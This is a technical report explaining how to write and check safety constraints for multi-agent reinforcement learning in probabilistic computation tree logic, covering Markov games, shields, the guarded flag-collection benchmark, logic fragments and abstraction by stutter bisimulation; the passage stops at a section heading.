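# Specifying and checking safety constraints for multi-agent reinforcement learning with probabilistic computation tree logic

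## Learning agents, Markov games and PCTL

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. Agents find out that an action is dangerous by taking it, and the usual training procedure does not limit how often they do so. One remedy is to write the safety requirement as a logical formula and have a program check whether the team's behaviour satisfies it. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) suits this purpose because its formulas can put bounds on probabilities, as in "a camera detects agent 1 with probability below 0.15".

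Hansson and Jonsson (1994), in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*, designed PCTL for requirements such as a 98% chance that a service follows a request within two seconds. They added time limits and probabilities to computation tree logic, which can state that something happens on every run of a system or on some run. In 2017 and 2018, George Mason and colleagues applied PCTL to a single learning agent under the name "assured reinforcement learning". They built a small model of the task by hand, verified policies on it, and let the agent learn only within the policies that passed. Two groups extended the idea to teams in 2021, and both called the result "assured multi-agent reinforcement learning". One method comes from the University of York and the other from Imperial College London, where El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check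 Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)*, claimed guarantees both during training and afterwards. Because the names coincide, this report calls them the York method and the Imperial method.

### How the agents learn

At each step an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The agent looks for a policy that maximizes the expected total reward r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

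The Imperial experiments use a form of Q-learning. Agent i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) of the total reward it can expect after taking action aᵢ in state s, and corrects the estimate after every step:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α · ( r + γ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) )

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the agent's own actions a′ in that state, and α is the learning rate. The bracketed term is the difference between the reward r plus the best return the agent expects from s′ and its previous estimate. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

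An agent has to try actions that do not look best to improve its estimates. In the Imperial set-up, all actions are random at first, and the random share then decays to one in ten. Each agent also learns on its own, treating its teammates as part of the environment, even though they keep changing as they learn. El Mqirmi and colleagues note that many algorithms are no longer guaranteed to converge when there are several agents. A safety argument for such a team therefore cannot assume that learning will converge to one particular policy.

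### Markov games, joint policies and induced chains

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. It is a tuple

M = ⟨S, A₁, …, Aₙ, P, R₁, …, Rₙ, γ⟩

where S is the set of states, Aᵢ is the set of actions of agent i, Rᵢ is its reward function and γ is the discount factor. The transition function P gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agents take the joint action ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, one action each, all at the same moment. The next state depends only on the present state and the joint action, not on how the team got there. With one agent, the Markov game becomes a Markov decision process (MDP).

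Two robots must pass a camera in a game with two states, "clear" and "captured". In the clear state, each robot can go or wait. If both wait, nothing happens. If only one goes, the camera catches it with probability 0.1. If both go, the probability of a capture is 0.3. The game never leaves the captured state. Because the risk of going depends on what the other robot does, a limit on the risk must apply to the joint policy ⟨π₁, …, πₙ⟩, which contains one policy for each agent, rather than to either robot's policy alone.

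Once the joint policy is fixed, the agents have no choices left and only chance remains. The result is the induced Markov chain. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give its transition probabilities for a policy π that looks only at the current state:

P^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

For a team, a stands for the joint action. Suppose robot 1 always goes and robot 2 goes or waits with equal probability. The probability of a capture in one step is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2, and the probability of a capture within two steps is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Each of these probabilities has a single value in the chain but is undefined in the game, which doesn't specify how the robots choose their actions.

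### The syntax and meaning of PCTL

PCTL formulas are built from labels, which are facts that hold or fail in a state, such as "captured". A labelling function assigns to every state the set of labels that hold there. The grammar has two levels:

```
state formulas   Φ ::= true | a | Φ ∧ Φ | ¬Φ | P~p(φ)
path formulas    φ ::= ○Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ U≤n Φ
```

In the upper line, a is a label, ∧ is "and", ¬ is "not", and ~ stands for one of <, ≤, > and ≥. State formulas are true or false in a state, and path formulas are true or false on a path, which is one run of the system. The path formula ○Φ requires Φ to hold in the next state. The path formula Φ₁ U Φ₂ ("until") requires Φ₂ to hold at some point and Φ₁ to hold at every step before it. The bounded form U≤n also requires that point to come within n steps.

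The operator P~p(φ) connects path formulas to state formulas. It holds in a state if the total probability of the paths that start there and satisfy φ meets the bound ~p. Katoen stresses in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that a state either satisfies a PCTL formula or does not, and that the probability serves only as a threshold.

"Eventually Φ", written ◇Φ, is short for true U Φ. "Always Φ", written □Φ, means that the path never reaches a state where Φ is false, so P≥p(□Φ) is short for P≤1−p(◇¬Φ). The Imperial method also uses an extended version of the logic, which has an operator R for bounds on expected reward.

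Suppose robot 1 always goes and robot 2 always waits, so that the risk of capture per step is 0.1. The formula P<0.2(◇≤2 captured), which says that the probability of capture within two steps is below 0.2, is true in the clear state because 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Without the time limit, the formula is false, because a robot that runs a risk of 0.1 at every step is eventually captured with probability 1. A formula with "eventually" constrains the overall risk, which can be large even when the risk per step is small.

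Since P~p(φ) is a state formula, it can be nested inside another state formula. P≥0.9(◇ P<0.05(◇ captured)) requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the team reaches a state from which its risk of capture is below 0.05.

### Two readings of the probability operator on a game

Hansson and Jonsson interpreted their formulas over Markov chains, where every path formula has one probability. In a Markov game, that probability depends on the joint policy, so P~p(φ) needs a further convention. On the all-policies reading, the formula is true if the bound holds under every joint policy. On the chosen-policy reading, it is true if the bound holds in the Markov chain induced by a joint policy chosen beforehand.

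The two readings give different results for the two robots. For the joint policy "robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits", P<0.2(◇≤2 captured) is true on the chosen-policy reading. It is false on the all-policies reading, because two robots that both keep going are captured within two steps with probability 0.51. The opposite requirement, P≥0.2(◇≤2 captured), is also false on the all-policies reading, because two robots that both wait run no risk of capture. Both formulas are therefore false on this reading, although one of them would have to be true in a Markov chain.

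In constrained learning, the specification must be read as a requirement on the chosen policy. Goodall and colleagues state the problem as a search for an optimal policy that satisfies the specification. If the requirement had to hold under every joint policy of the original game, it would fail whenever some joint policy could do enough harm to violate it. If it did hold, every joint policy would already satisfy it, so learning would need no constraint.

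The Imperial paper uses both readings, so a reader has to keep track of which is meant. Its checking stage restricts the model to one joint policy before evaluating the formulas. Its proof that a smaller model satisfies the same formulas as the original covers all policies, so a formula counts as false if any policy breaks the bound. The all-policies reading is useful in training, where the goal is for every policy that remains to be safe once the dangerous choices have been removed from the game.

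### Model checkers and shields

A model checker is a program that computes whether a model satisfies a formula. PRISM and Storm are the usual ones for PCTL, and the Imperial method uses Storm. The program starts with the innermost parts of the formula and works outwards, finding the states in which each part holds. For "eventually captured" on a chain, it solves a system of linear equations in which the probability from each state is the weighted average of the probabilities from its successors. For the robot that runs a risk of 0.1 per step, the equation is x = 0.1 + 0.9x, so x = 1. If the policies are not fixed, the model checker can compute the lowest and highest probabilities over all of them, which is enough to decide whether the formula holds under the all-policies reading. Hansson and Jonsson's algorithms for Markov chains use a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in the size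 of the formula and the chain, but the number of states in the chain grows exponentially with the number of agents.

A shield sits between the agents and the environment and lets through only actions that are compatible with the safety constraint. Unlike a model checker, which evaluates a model, a shield checks each action while the agents are running. When an agent proposes a forbidden action, some shields replace it with a safe one. The Imperial shield instead blocks the action, leaves the agent where it is and gives it a reward of −1, so that the agent learns to avoid the action and can later do without the shield. All shields rely on some knowledge of what an action may lead to, and they work only as well as that knowledge allows.

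### The guarded flag-collection domain

El Mqirmi and colleagues test their method on the guarded flag-collection domain, which they took over from Mason's single-agent work and extended to a team. Three agents move through a building of halls and rooms. They try to collect six flags, labelled A to F, and then to reach a goal area. Cameras watch four of the passages between halls and rooms. An agent that uses such a passage can cross it in direct view of the camera, in partial view or hidden, with these probabilities of detection:

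| Way of crossing | HallA–RoomA | HallB–RoomB | HallB–RoomC | RoomC–RoomE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| In partial view | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| In direct view | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

An agent stops navigating when it is detected or reaches the goal. The episode ends when all three agents have stopped or the steps run out. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each flag it collects and 1 for reaching the goal. Detection carries no separate penalty, but the agent loses the chance to earn any remaining rewards, so it has little reason to be careful when few rewards remain.

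The table gives the risk for each crossing, so the total risk grows over a trip. If detections are independent, an agent that goes from HallA to RoomA and back gets caught with probability 0.33 in direct view (1 − 0.82²) and 0.12 if it stays hidden. The trip from HallB through RoomC to RoomE and back has four watched crossings, and even an agent that hides on all of them gets caught with probability 0.22. In the Imperial paper, the risk must stay below 0.15 for agent 1 and below 0.3 for each of agents 2 and 3. Under those limits, agents 2 and 3 can make the trip to RoomE but agent 1 cannot.

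The domain's state space grows from about 15,000 states with one agent to about 820 million with three, so the method verifies policies on a much smaller abstract model.

### Three claims about safety

"The agents are safe" can mean at least three things, and papers on safe learning do not always say which one they have shown.

The weakest claim is that the joint policy the team uses after training satisfies the formula. This can be true even if the team exceeded the limits during training. Training starts with random behaviour, and when the Imperial agents acted at random without a shield, the cameras caught agent 1 with probability 0.49, agent 2 with 0.46 and agent 3 with 0.52, all far above the limits.

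A stronger claim is that every policy used in training also satisfies the formula. The Imperial paper makes this claim when it states that its agents always meet the safety constraints during training. With the shield in place, the same random agents got caught with probabilities of 0, 0.10 and 0.07, all within the limits. However, learning agents often change policy in the middle of an episode, and switching between two policies that are each safe can be unsafe. Suppose agent 1 has one policy that makes a hidden return trip to RoomA early on, with a risk of 0.12, and another that makes a hidden return trip to RoomB later, with a risk of 0.10. Both respect the limit of 0.15. If an update switches the agent from the first policy to the second between the trips, it makes both trips, and its risk is 0.20. A shield avoids this if it guarantees the bound for every way of choosing actions, including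 those that depend on the history of the run. Goodall and colleagues define policies this broadly and present a shield for single agents under which every policy is safe.

Neither claim means that no violation ever happens. Under a limit of 0.3, agent 2 could still be captured almost 6,000 times in the 20,000 training episodes of the Imperial experiments. Excluding captures altogether requires a bound of zero, which Goodall and colleagues call hard or almost-sure safety, as opposed to safety with a bounded risk. For a property like "never captured", a zero probability of violation means that no capture can occur, because any capture happens after finitely many steps, and in a model with finitely many states every possible finite sequence of steps has a probability above zero. In the flag domain, only an agent that avoids all four watched passages can meet this standard, because even the safest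 hidden crossing carries a risk of 0.05.

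## Turning a safety requirement into a PCTL formula

A guarantee covers only what the formula states. If the designer overlooks a hazard, or bounds the risk for only one agent when the requirement concerns the whole team, the formula can still pass model checking. To write a formula, the designer chooses the labels, decides whose safety the requirement concerns, picks a temporal operator and a horizon, and sets the threshold. The designer then checks the set of formulas for gaps and redundancy.

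### From a sentence to a formula

The first step is to define labels, because a formula can refer only to labelled facts. In the flag domain, captured₁ is true once a camera has detected agent 1, and goal₁ is true once agent 1 has reached the goal area. El Mqirmi and colleagues generate their abstract model automatically, but someone who knows the domain still has to supply the labelling. They separate labels that depend on only one agent, such as its position, from labels that depend on the whole team, such as which flags the agents have collected.

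The designer also decides how long a label stays true. The label captured₁ remains true after detection because a captured agent stops navigating. If it were true only at the moment of detection, "all agents captured" would hold only if all three agents were detected at the same step.

A label can also encode information about the past. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli do this for a media-streaming task in which a controller sends packets at a fast or a slow rate. They add to the state a count of how often the controller has chosen the fast rate, and label a state "unsafe" when the count exceeds half the length of the episode. This turns a limit on a running total into a limit on reaching a labelled state, but it also enlarges the state space.

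Everyday language is often vague about whose safety is at stake. "The robots must not get caught" could be about each robot, about all three together, or about any one of them. These readings need different labels: captured₁, captured₂ and captured₃ for the individual agents, captured_all for "all three are captured", and captured_any for "at least one is captured". Since captures are permanent, the probabilities always have the same order:

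P(◇ captured_all) ≤ P(◇ capturedᵢ) ≤ P(◇ captured_any)

With the same threshold, a limit on captured_any is therefore the strictest and a limit on captured_all the loosest.

The wording of the requirement usually determines the temporal operator. "Never" becomes "always not", and "not before" becomes an "until". The horizon needs more thought. An "eventually" without a step limit covers a whole run of the model, which in the flag domain is one episode. *Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL)*, a documentation page for the MASA-Safe-RL software library, describes temporal operators that all have step limits, which suits simulations of finite length. The Imperial method cannot use step limits because one step of its abstract model may represent many steps of the original.

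The threshold depends on how much harm the event does. El Mqirmi and colleagues give the agents different limits because some robots may be more valuable than others. The designer should also check which actions a threshold still allows. In the flag domain, a limit of P<0.05(◇ captured₁) would keep agent 1 out of every watched passage, because each crossing carries a capture risk of at least 0.05.

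### The constraints of the flag domain

The Imperial paper lists three safety constraints (S) and four optimality constraints (O). Its numbering skips O₄.

| | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | All agents get caught with probability below 0.15 | P<0.15(◇ captured_all) |
| S₂ | Agent 1 gets caught with probability below 0.15 | P<0.15(◇ captured₁) |
| S₃ | Agents 2 and 3 each get caught with probability below 0.3 | P<0.3(◇ capturedᵢ), i = 2, 3 |
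| O₁ | All agents reach the goal with probability at least 0.8 | P≥0.8(◇ goal_all) |
| O₂ | Agent 1 reaches the goal with probability at least 0.85 | P≥0.85(◇ goal₁) |
| O₃ | Agents 2 and 3 each reach the goal with probability at least 0.8 | P≥0.8(◇ goalᵢ), i = 2, 3 |
| O₅ | The team's expected reward is at least 7 | R≥7(◇ end_all) |

The label end_all marks the states in which all three agents have stopped. The highest possible reward is 9, for six flags and three agents at the goal.

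El Mqirmi and colleagues check the safety constraints on a pessimistic version of the abstract model, in which agents cross the watched passages in direct view. They check the optimality constraints on an optimistic version, in which agents cross them while hidden.

S₁ is redundant. Whenever all three agents are captured, agent 1 is captured too, so the probability of capturing all three cannot exceed the probability of capturing agent 1, which S₂ already keeps below 0.15.

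In S₁, the label captured_all means that all three agents are captured. The English version, "all agents will be caught with probability below 0.15", could also be read as a limit on any capture, but the results rule that out for the formula. For the joint policy that El Mqirmi and colleagues selected, the model checker gave captured_all a probability of 0, although agent 2 is caught with probability 0.297.

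No safety constraint limits the chance of losing at least one agent. The most that follows from S₂ and S₃ is the union bound, which adds up the individual risks:

P(◇ captured_any) ≤ P(◇ captured₁) + P(◇ captured₂) + P(◇ captured₃) < 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.75

If each agent's risk lay just under its limit, the chance of losing at least one agent would be close to 0.75 if no two agents were ever caught in the same episode, and about 0.58 if the captures were independent. The selected policy is less risky because agent 1 is never caught and agent 3 is caught with probability 0.176 on the pessimistic model. Even so, the chance of losing at least one agent is between 0.297 and 0.473, and would be about 0.42 if the captures were independent.

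The optimality constraints partly fill this gap. A captured agent can no longer reach the goal, so O₁ implies that the probability that at least one agent is captured is at most 0.2. But this bound holds only on the optimistic model, where the agents stay hidden at every crossing. A designer who wants a limit for the team can add one to the safety constraints, for example P<0.3(◇ captured_any). S₃ would then be redundant, because neither agent 2 nor agent 3 can have a higher risk than the team. The selected policy would fail the new constraint unless nearly all captures of agent 3 happened in episodes in which agent 2 was also captured.

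O₃ is also redundant, because all agents can reach the goal only if agents 2 and 3 do. O₂ is still needed, because O₁ alone guarantees agent 1 only a 0.8 probability of reaching the goal.

### What each fragment can express

Many methods accept only a fragment of PCTL, so the choice of method limits which requirements a designer can write. Each fragment in this table contains the ones above it.

| Fragment | What it allows | Example |
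|---|---|---|
| Single avoidance bound | One limit on the probability of reaching a labelled state | P≤0.15(◇ captured₁) |
| Several avoidance bounds | Any number of limits that must hold together | P≤0.15(◇ captured₁) ∧ P≤0.3(◇ captured₂) |
| CPCTL | Safety properties with probability bounds inside other bounds | P≥0.9(□ P≥0.6(□ ¬captured₁)) |
| Weak PCTL | All of PCTL except "next" and "within n steps" | P≥0.8(◇ goal_all) |
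| Full PCTL | "Next" and "within n steps" as well | P≤0.05(◇≤20 captured₁) |

Weak PCTL keeps the state formulas of PCTL and allows only one kind of path formula, Φ U Φ. It can express all the flag-domain constraints except O₅, which needs the reward operator.

Continuing PCTL, or CPCTL, comes from Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*. Its grammar is short:

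```
state formulas   Φ ::= a | ¬a | Φ ∧ Φ | P≥q(φ)
path formulas    φ ::= Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂)
```

The operator W is the "weak until". A path satisfies Φ₁ W Φ₂ if it satisfies Φ₁ U Φ₂ or if Φ₁ holds forever, so "always Φ" is the special case Φ W false. The name "continuing" refers to a property of these formulas: a run can put off satisfying one for as long as it stays in states with the right labels, provided that it satisfies the formula later. The repeated Φ₁ in the grammar means that Φ₁ must still hold at the moment when Φ₂ becomes true. (Ohlmann and colleagues print a definition of "until" that already includes this condition. The restriction has an effect only with the standard definition, in which Φ₁ must hold before that moment but not at it.)

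Suppose agent 1 may enter RoomE only if agent 2 is there too. With an ordinary weak until, the path formula is ¬inE₁ W (inE₁ ∧ inE₂). The continuing form would require agent 1 to be outside and inside RoomE at the same moment, which is impossible, so the formula would forbid agent 1 from ever entering. CPCTL also lacks "or" between state formulas, so it cannot express that at least one of agents 2 and 3 must have a low risk. It contains only safety properties, so it cannot require an agent to reach the goal.

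CPCTL formulas have equivalents in weak PCTL, because a weak until fails exactly when a certain ordinary until succeeds:

P≥q(Φ₁ W Ψ) is equivalent to P≤1−q((Φ₁ ∧ ¬Ψ) U (¬Φ₁ ∧ ¬Ψ))

An abstract model that preserves weak PCTL therefore preserves CPCTL too. CPCTL is a narrower language, but Ohlmann and colleagues give an algorithm for it that finds a policy for a single agent, provided some policy satisfies the formula with some margin. They also report that no algorithm can solve this problem for a version of PCTL with step limits when policies may depend on the history of the run. The question is open for PCTL without step limits.

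### A nested formula in plain words

In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a nested formula. For agent 1 in the flag domain it becomes

P≥0.9(□ P≥0.6(□ ¬captured₁))

The formula means that, with probability at least 0.9, agent 1 always has at least a 0.6 chance of never being captured. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that a human might take over if this chance falls below 0.6. The outer bound then limits how often a human has to take over.

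The formula also limits the probability of capture to 0.1. Once agent 1 is captured, its chance of avoiding capture is 0, so every run with a capture breaks the inner bound.

A plain limit of 0.1 on captures is weaker than the nested formula, as two routes show. On route A, agent 1 always enters a passage where a camera catches it with probability 0.1. On route B, it strays with probability 0.2 into a passage where the risk is 0.5, and otherwise faces no risk. Both routes lead to capture with probability 0.1, so both meet the plain limit. On route A, the chance of avoiding capture stays at 0.9 or higher until a capture happens, so only the captured runs break the inner bound and the nested formula is true. On route B, every run that strays breaks the inner bound, even if the camera then misses the agent. Only 0.8 of the runs keep to the bound, so the nested formula is false.

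If both captures happen at the same step, the routes produce the same sequences of labels with the same probabilities. A formula without nesting depends only on these sequences and their probabilities, so it has the same truth value for each route. This is why some CPCTL formulas have no equivalent without nesting, which Ohlmann and colleagues state as a theorem.

Nesting can also change which policy is best. Ohlmann and colleagues give an example in which both thresholds are 7/12. The policy that best avoids the bad label does so with probability 3/4, but it stays in acceptable states with probability only 1/2, so it fails the formula. Another policy stays in acceptable states with probability 2/3 and passes. In this example, all the bounds in a formula refer to the same policy. Under a common convention, a model checker may instead evaluate each bound with a different policy.

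### Expected cost, linear temporal logic and rPATL

Most research on safe reinforcement learning limits an expected cost instead of a probability. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form, in which cₜ is the cost at step t and d is the limit:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, and a run can fail only once, the expected discounted sum of costs is close to the probability of failure. The two differ because the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later failures. Suppose γ is 0.99 and agent 1 gets caught at step 50 with probability 0.24. The expected cost is 0.24 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.145, which meets a limit of 0.15 even though the probability of capture is 0.24.

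When an event can happen repeatedly, the two kinds of limit differ even without discounting. An agent that passes a hazard once in every run has the same expected count as an agent that passes it ten times in one run out of ten, but the first has a probability of 1 of passing it and the second has a probability of 0.1. PCTL can limit this probability, which a limit on the expected count cannot do. A cost constraint can require the expected number of captured agents to be at most 0.5. Basic PCTL cannot express this because it has no way to add up probabilities, though PCTL's reward operator R can.

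Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs and lets temporal operators combine freely. With a probability threshold in front, it can express "with probability at least 0.8, agent 1 visits both RoomA and RoomB":

P≥0.8(◇ inA₁ ∧ ◇ inB₁)

PCTL does not allow this formula, because each of its temporal operators needs its own probability bound. The PCTL formula P≥0.8(◇ inA₁) ∧ P≥0.8(◇ inB₁) is weaker, because an agent could satisfy it and still visit both rooms in only 60% of its runs. A designer who has to use PCTL can add a label for "has visited both rooms". Conversely, PCTL can express the nested formula from the previous section, but an LTL formula with a threshold cannot, because it depends only on sequences of labels and so cannot distinguish route A from route B.

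The logic rPATL extends PCTL with statements about what a group of players can enforce, whatever the others do. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use it for a grid world in which an adversary patrols. Their query is

«agent» Pmin=? [F "AgentCaught"]

where F means "eventually". The answer is the lowest probability of capture that the agent can guarantee if the adversary plays as well as possible against it. In the flag domain, «1,2» P<0.15(◇ captured₁) would mean that agents 1 and 2 have a joint strategy that keeps agent 1's risk below 0.15 regardless of what agent 3 does. PCTL has no operator for this, since it cannot divide the players into a coalition and its opponents.

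An rPATL coalition formula describes what the agents can enforce, which may differ from what they do after training. For example, «1,2,3» P<0.15(◇ captured₁) is true in the flag domain because the agents could all stand still, even if the trained agents are reckless. Judging the trained agents requires checking their induced Markov chain. Also, several rPATL formulas can each be true without a single policy that satisfies them all. An agent may be able to stay safe by waiting, or reach the goal by taking risks, but be unable to reach the goal safely.

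Software tends to treat these kinds of requirement separately. For example, the menu in MASA-Safe-RL's *Constraints* has separate entries for constrained MDPs, LTL and PCTL. Its only entry for several agents is the constrained Markov game.

### Common errors

A limit on the risk per episode allows a higher risk over the system's lifetime. If a camera catches agent 1 with probability 0.15 in each episode, and episodes are independent, the probability that it catches the agent at least once in ten episodes is 0.80. Keeping the risk at 0.15 over a hundred episodes would require a limit of about 0.0016 per episode.

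A shield's limit on the risk of each action can similarly be mistaken for a limit on total risk. In the tool by Pranger and Könighofer, the user sets a threshold for the risk of each action, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Their sample code uses a threshold of 0.05 and a horizon of 15 steps. An agent that takes ten separate risks of 0.05 respects this threshold every time, yet its total risk is 0.40.

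The labels may not cover a hazard at all. The flag-domain constraints refer to captures, goals and the end of navigation, so two robots could collide in a hallway without violating any of them. Later checks cannot reveal the omission, because the model checker and the shield use the same labels as the formula. A designer can find it only by comparing the labels with a list of hazards compiled independently of the model.

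The difference between < and ≤ matters when a probability lies exactly on the threshold. If agent 1 crosses once from HallB to RoomB in direct view and uses no other watched passage, its risk of capture is exactly 0.15. This violates S₂, which requires a risk below 0.15, but would satisfy P≤0.15(◇ captured₁). CPCTL allows only non-strict bounds, so a designer translating S₂ into it must lower the limit slightly, for example to 0.149.

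Rewriting a formula with negation can also introduce this kind of mistake. The MASA-Safe-RL documentation equates P≥p(□≤B Φ) with ¬P≥1−p(◇≤B ¬Φ), but the inner bound should be strict, >1−p. When p = 1, the documented version requires the probability of a violation to be below 0, which is impossible, so the formula is false even for a system that never fails.

The name of a software component can also be misleading. MASA-Safe-RL's *Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL) Constraint* describes a monitor that records whether anything unsafe has happened in the current episode. The monitor stores the user's probability threshold but does not use it and, according to the documentation, computes no probability. A single episode without a violation does not show that the risk is below 0.15.

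Agents can satisfy safety formulas by doing nothing. Three agents that never leave their starting positions meet S₁, S₂ and S₃ because no camera ever sees them. They fail O₁, O₂ and O₃, which is one reason to specify goal requirements as well as safety requirements. CPCTL cannot express goal requirements, so only the reward gives the agents an incentive to move.

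## Building a model small enough to check

The flag domain has 15,000 states with one agent and 820 million with three. Its six flags can be collected or uncollected in 2⁶ = 64 combinations. If each agent can be in about 234 situations, one agent has 234 × 64 ≈ 15,000 states and three agents have 234³ × 64 ≈ 820 million, matching both totals. A fourth agent would raise the total to about 190 billion. A model checker that lists states one by one needs at least one number per state, which takes 6.6 gigabytes for three agents, excluding transitions.

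Most of these states differ only in an agent's exact position in a hall or room, which doesn't affect any of the flag-domain formulas. If each agent had only eleven situations, say ten areas and "captured", the same count would give 11³ × 64 ≈ 85,000 states. The hard part is showing that a formula true on the small model is also true on the large one. The Imperial method provides a proof of equivalence, while the York method relies on the designer's judgement.

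### The abstract Markov game

An abstract Markov game differs from the original in its states and its actions. An abstraction function z assigns every original state s to an abstract state z(s). In the Imperial method, z initially groups states that have the same labels, so all positions in HallA become one abstract state if their other labels match.

The model uses options in place of actions. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, where I is the set of states in which an agent may start the option, π is the policy the agent follows while the option runs, and β is the set of states in which the option ends. For example, the option "Go from HallA to RoomA" may take twenty steps from one corner of the hall and two from another.

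Agents finish their options at different times, so El Mqirmi and colleagues let the team choose a new joint option only when all agents have finished. An agent that finishes early waits for the others. This rule keeps decisions synchronous, so that one abstract transition corresponds to one joint option. The team also makes fewer decisions, which makes the abstract game smaller.

The transition probabilities and rewards of the abstract game are weighted averages over the original states:

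P̄(s̄, o, s̄′) = Σₛ w(s) · Σₛ′ P(s, o, s′)

R̄ᵢ(s̄, o) = Σₛ w(s) · Rᵢ(s, o)

Here s runs over the original states in s̄, s′ runs over those in s̄′, and P(s, o, s′) is the probability that the joint option o, started in s, ends in s′. The weight w(s) is the share of s in its abstract state. *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017) uses the same formulas for a single agent and bases the weights on how often the agent is expected to be in s when it is in s̄.

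These averages can understate the risk. Suppose a robot can enter a hall at two places. From the first, it can only cross the next doorway in direct view of the camera, with a risk of 0.18, and from the second, it can only cross hidden from the camera, with a risk of 0.06. With equal weights, the abstract risk is 0.12, but if the trained robot always enters at the first place, its risk is 0.18. The right weights depend on the policy, but the designer needs the abstract game before there is a policy. The average doesn't depend on the weights if a joint option has the same outcome probabilities from every state in the group.

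### Stutter bisimulation on a small example

Stutter bisimulation is a precise form of this requirement. Two games are stutter bisimilar if they behave alike when we ignore "stutter" steps, which change no label. El Mqirmi and colleagues adapted the definition to Markov games from earlier work on systems without multiple agents.

In the following example, one robot stands in HallA and can cross into RoomA. It can also wait in any state. The original game is on the left and the abstract game on the right.

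```
h1 <-> h2 <-> h3 --cross--> r  (0.94)      H --cross--> R  (0.94)
                       \--> c  (0.06)            \--> C  (0.06)

h1, h2, h3 and H:  "in HallA"
r and R:           "in RoomA"
c and C:           "captured"
```

The relation between the two games puts their states into the groups {h1, h2, h3, H}, {r, R} and {c, C}. It is a stutter bisimulation if it meets all of these conditions:

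- **Every state has a partner.** Each original state shares a group with some abstract state, and each abstract state with some original one.
- **Partners have the same labels.** This rules out a group that contains both r and c.
- **The abstract game can match every original action.** For each joint action in an original state, its partner has a joint option that leads to every group with the same probability. "Cross" in H matches "cross" in h3. The step from h1 to h2 stays within the group, so "wait" in H matches it.
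- **The original game can match every abstract action.** "Cross" in H needs a counterpart from h1, where the robot cannot cross at once. The option "right, right, cross" will do, because it ends in r with probability 0.94 and in c with probability 0.06.
- **Nothing else happens on the way.** While a matching option runs, the state must stay in the starting group until it switches to the final group. This is the branching condition.

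The branching condition is needed because routes with the same outcome can satisfy different formulas. If the robot could also reach RoomA through RoomB, with the same overall risk, this detour would have the same outcome as "cross" but pass through a state with a different label. A formula such as P≥0.9(¬inB₁ U inA₁), which requires that, with probability at least 0.9, agent 1 stays out of RoomB until it is in RoomA, would be true of "cross" but false of the detour.

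The definition also covers runs that never leave a group. If the robot can stay in HallA forever, its abstract counterpart must be able to stay in H forever. Without "wait" in H, the robot would try to cross under every policy of the abstract game, and a formula that requires an eventual crossing or capture would be true in the abstract game but false in the original.

The branching condition is demanding for a team. If one joint option takes agent 1 into RoomA and agent 2 into RoomB, both must pass their doorways at the same step. If agent 1 goes first, the team enters a state where agent 1 has its final labels and agent 2 still has its starting ones, and that state belongs to neither group. Agents can meet the condition by waiting for each other at the doorways, so in theory it doesn't restrict what the team can achieve. But it would make a shield intervene constantly during training.

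### The preservation theorem

El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that if two games M₁ and M₂ are stutter bisimilar, then for every weak PCTL formula Φ

M₁ satisfies Φ if and only if M₂ satisfies Φ.

The proof has two parts. The first takes any policy in one game and builds a matching policy in the other, step by step. Whenever the original policy makes a move, the matching policy starts an option that leads to the same groups with the same probabilities. The resulting runs can be cut into segments that correspond group by group, and each class of corresponding runs has the same probability in both games.

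The other part is an induction on the structure of the formula. A formula that is a single label has the same truth value in both partners because partners have the same labels, and the cases for "and" and "not" follow directly. An "until" is true on a run exactly when it is true on a corresponding run, since both pass through the same groups in the same order. If a bound such as P≥p(φ) fails in M₂, then some policy of M₂ gives φ a probability below p. The matching policy of M₁ gives φ the same probability, so the bound fails in M₁ too. The same argument with M₁ and M₂ swapped proves the converse.

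The matching policy may need memory. An original policy can send the robot to RoomA from h1 and to RoomB from h3, whereas an abstract policy that depends only on the current state has to make one choice for H. The theorem still holds, because memoryless policies attain the highest and lowest probabilities of an "until" over all policies of a finite model. But a search for a joint policy among memoryless abstract policies can miss a good policy of the original game.

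The proof extends the theorem to bounds on expected reward, although the definition of stutter bisimulation does not mention rewards. The extension works in the flag domain because a reward always comes with a change of label, such as a new flag or an agent at the goal. In a domain that gave the robots a negative reward for every step, h1 and h3 could be partners and still have different expected rewards.

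The theorem also compares whole games under the all-policies reading, while the Imperial method checks the abstract game under one fixed joint policy. The result applies to the original game only if the agents there follow the options of that joint policy. Even then, an agent may linger in HallA forever although the abstract policy makes it cross. An upper bound on capture still holds because lingering cannot increase the number of captures, but a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal does not.

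### Why step limits are lost

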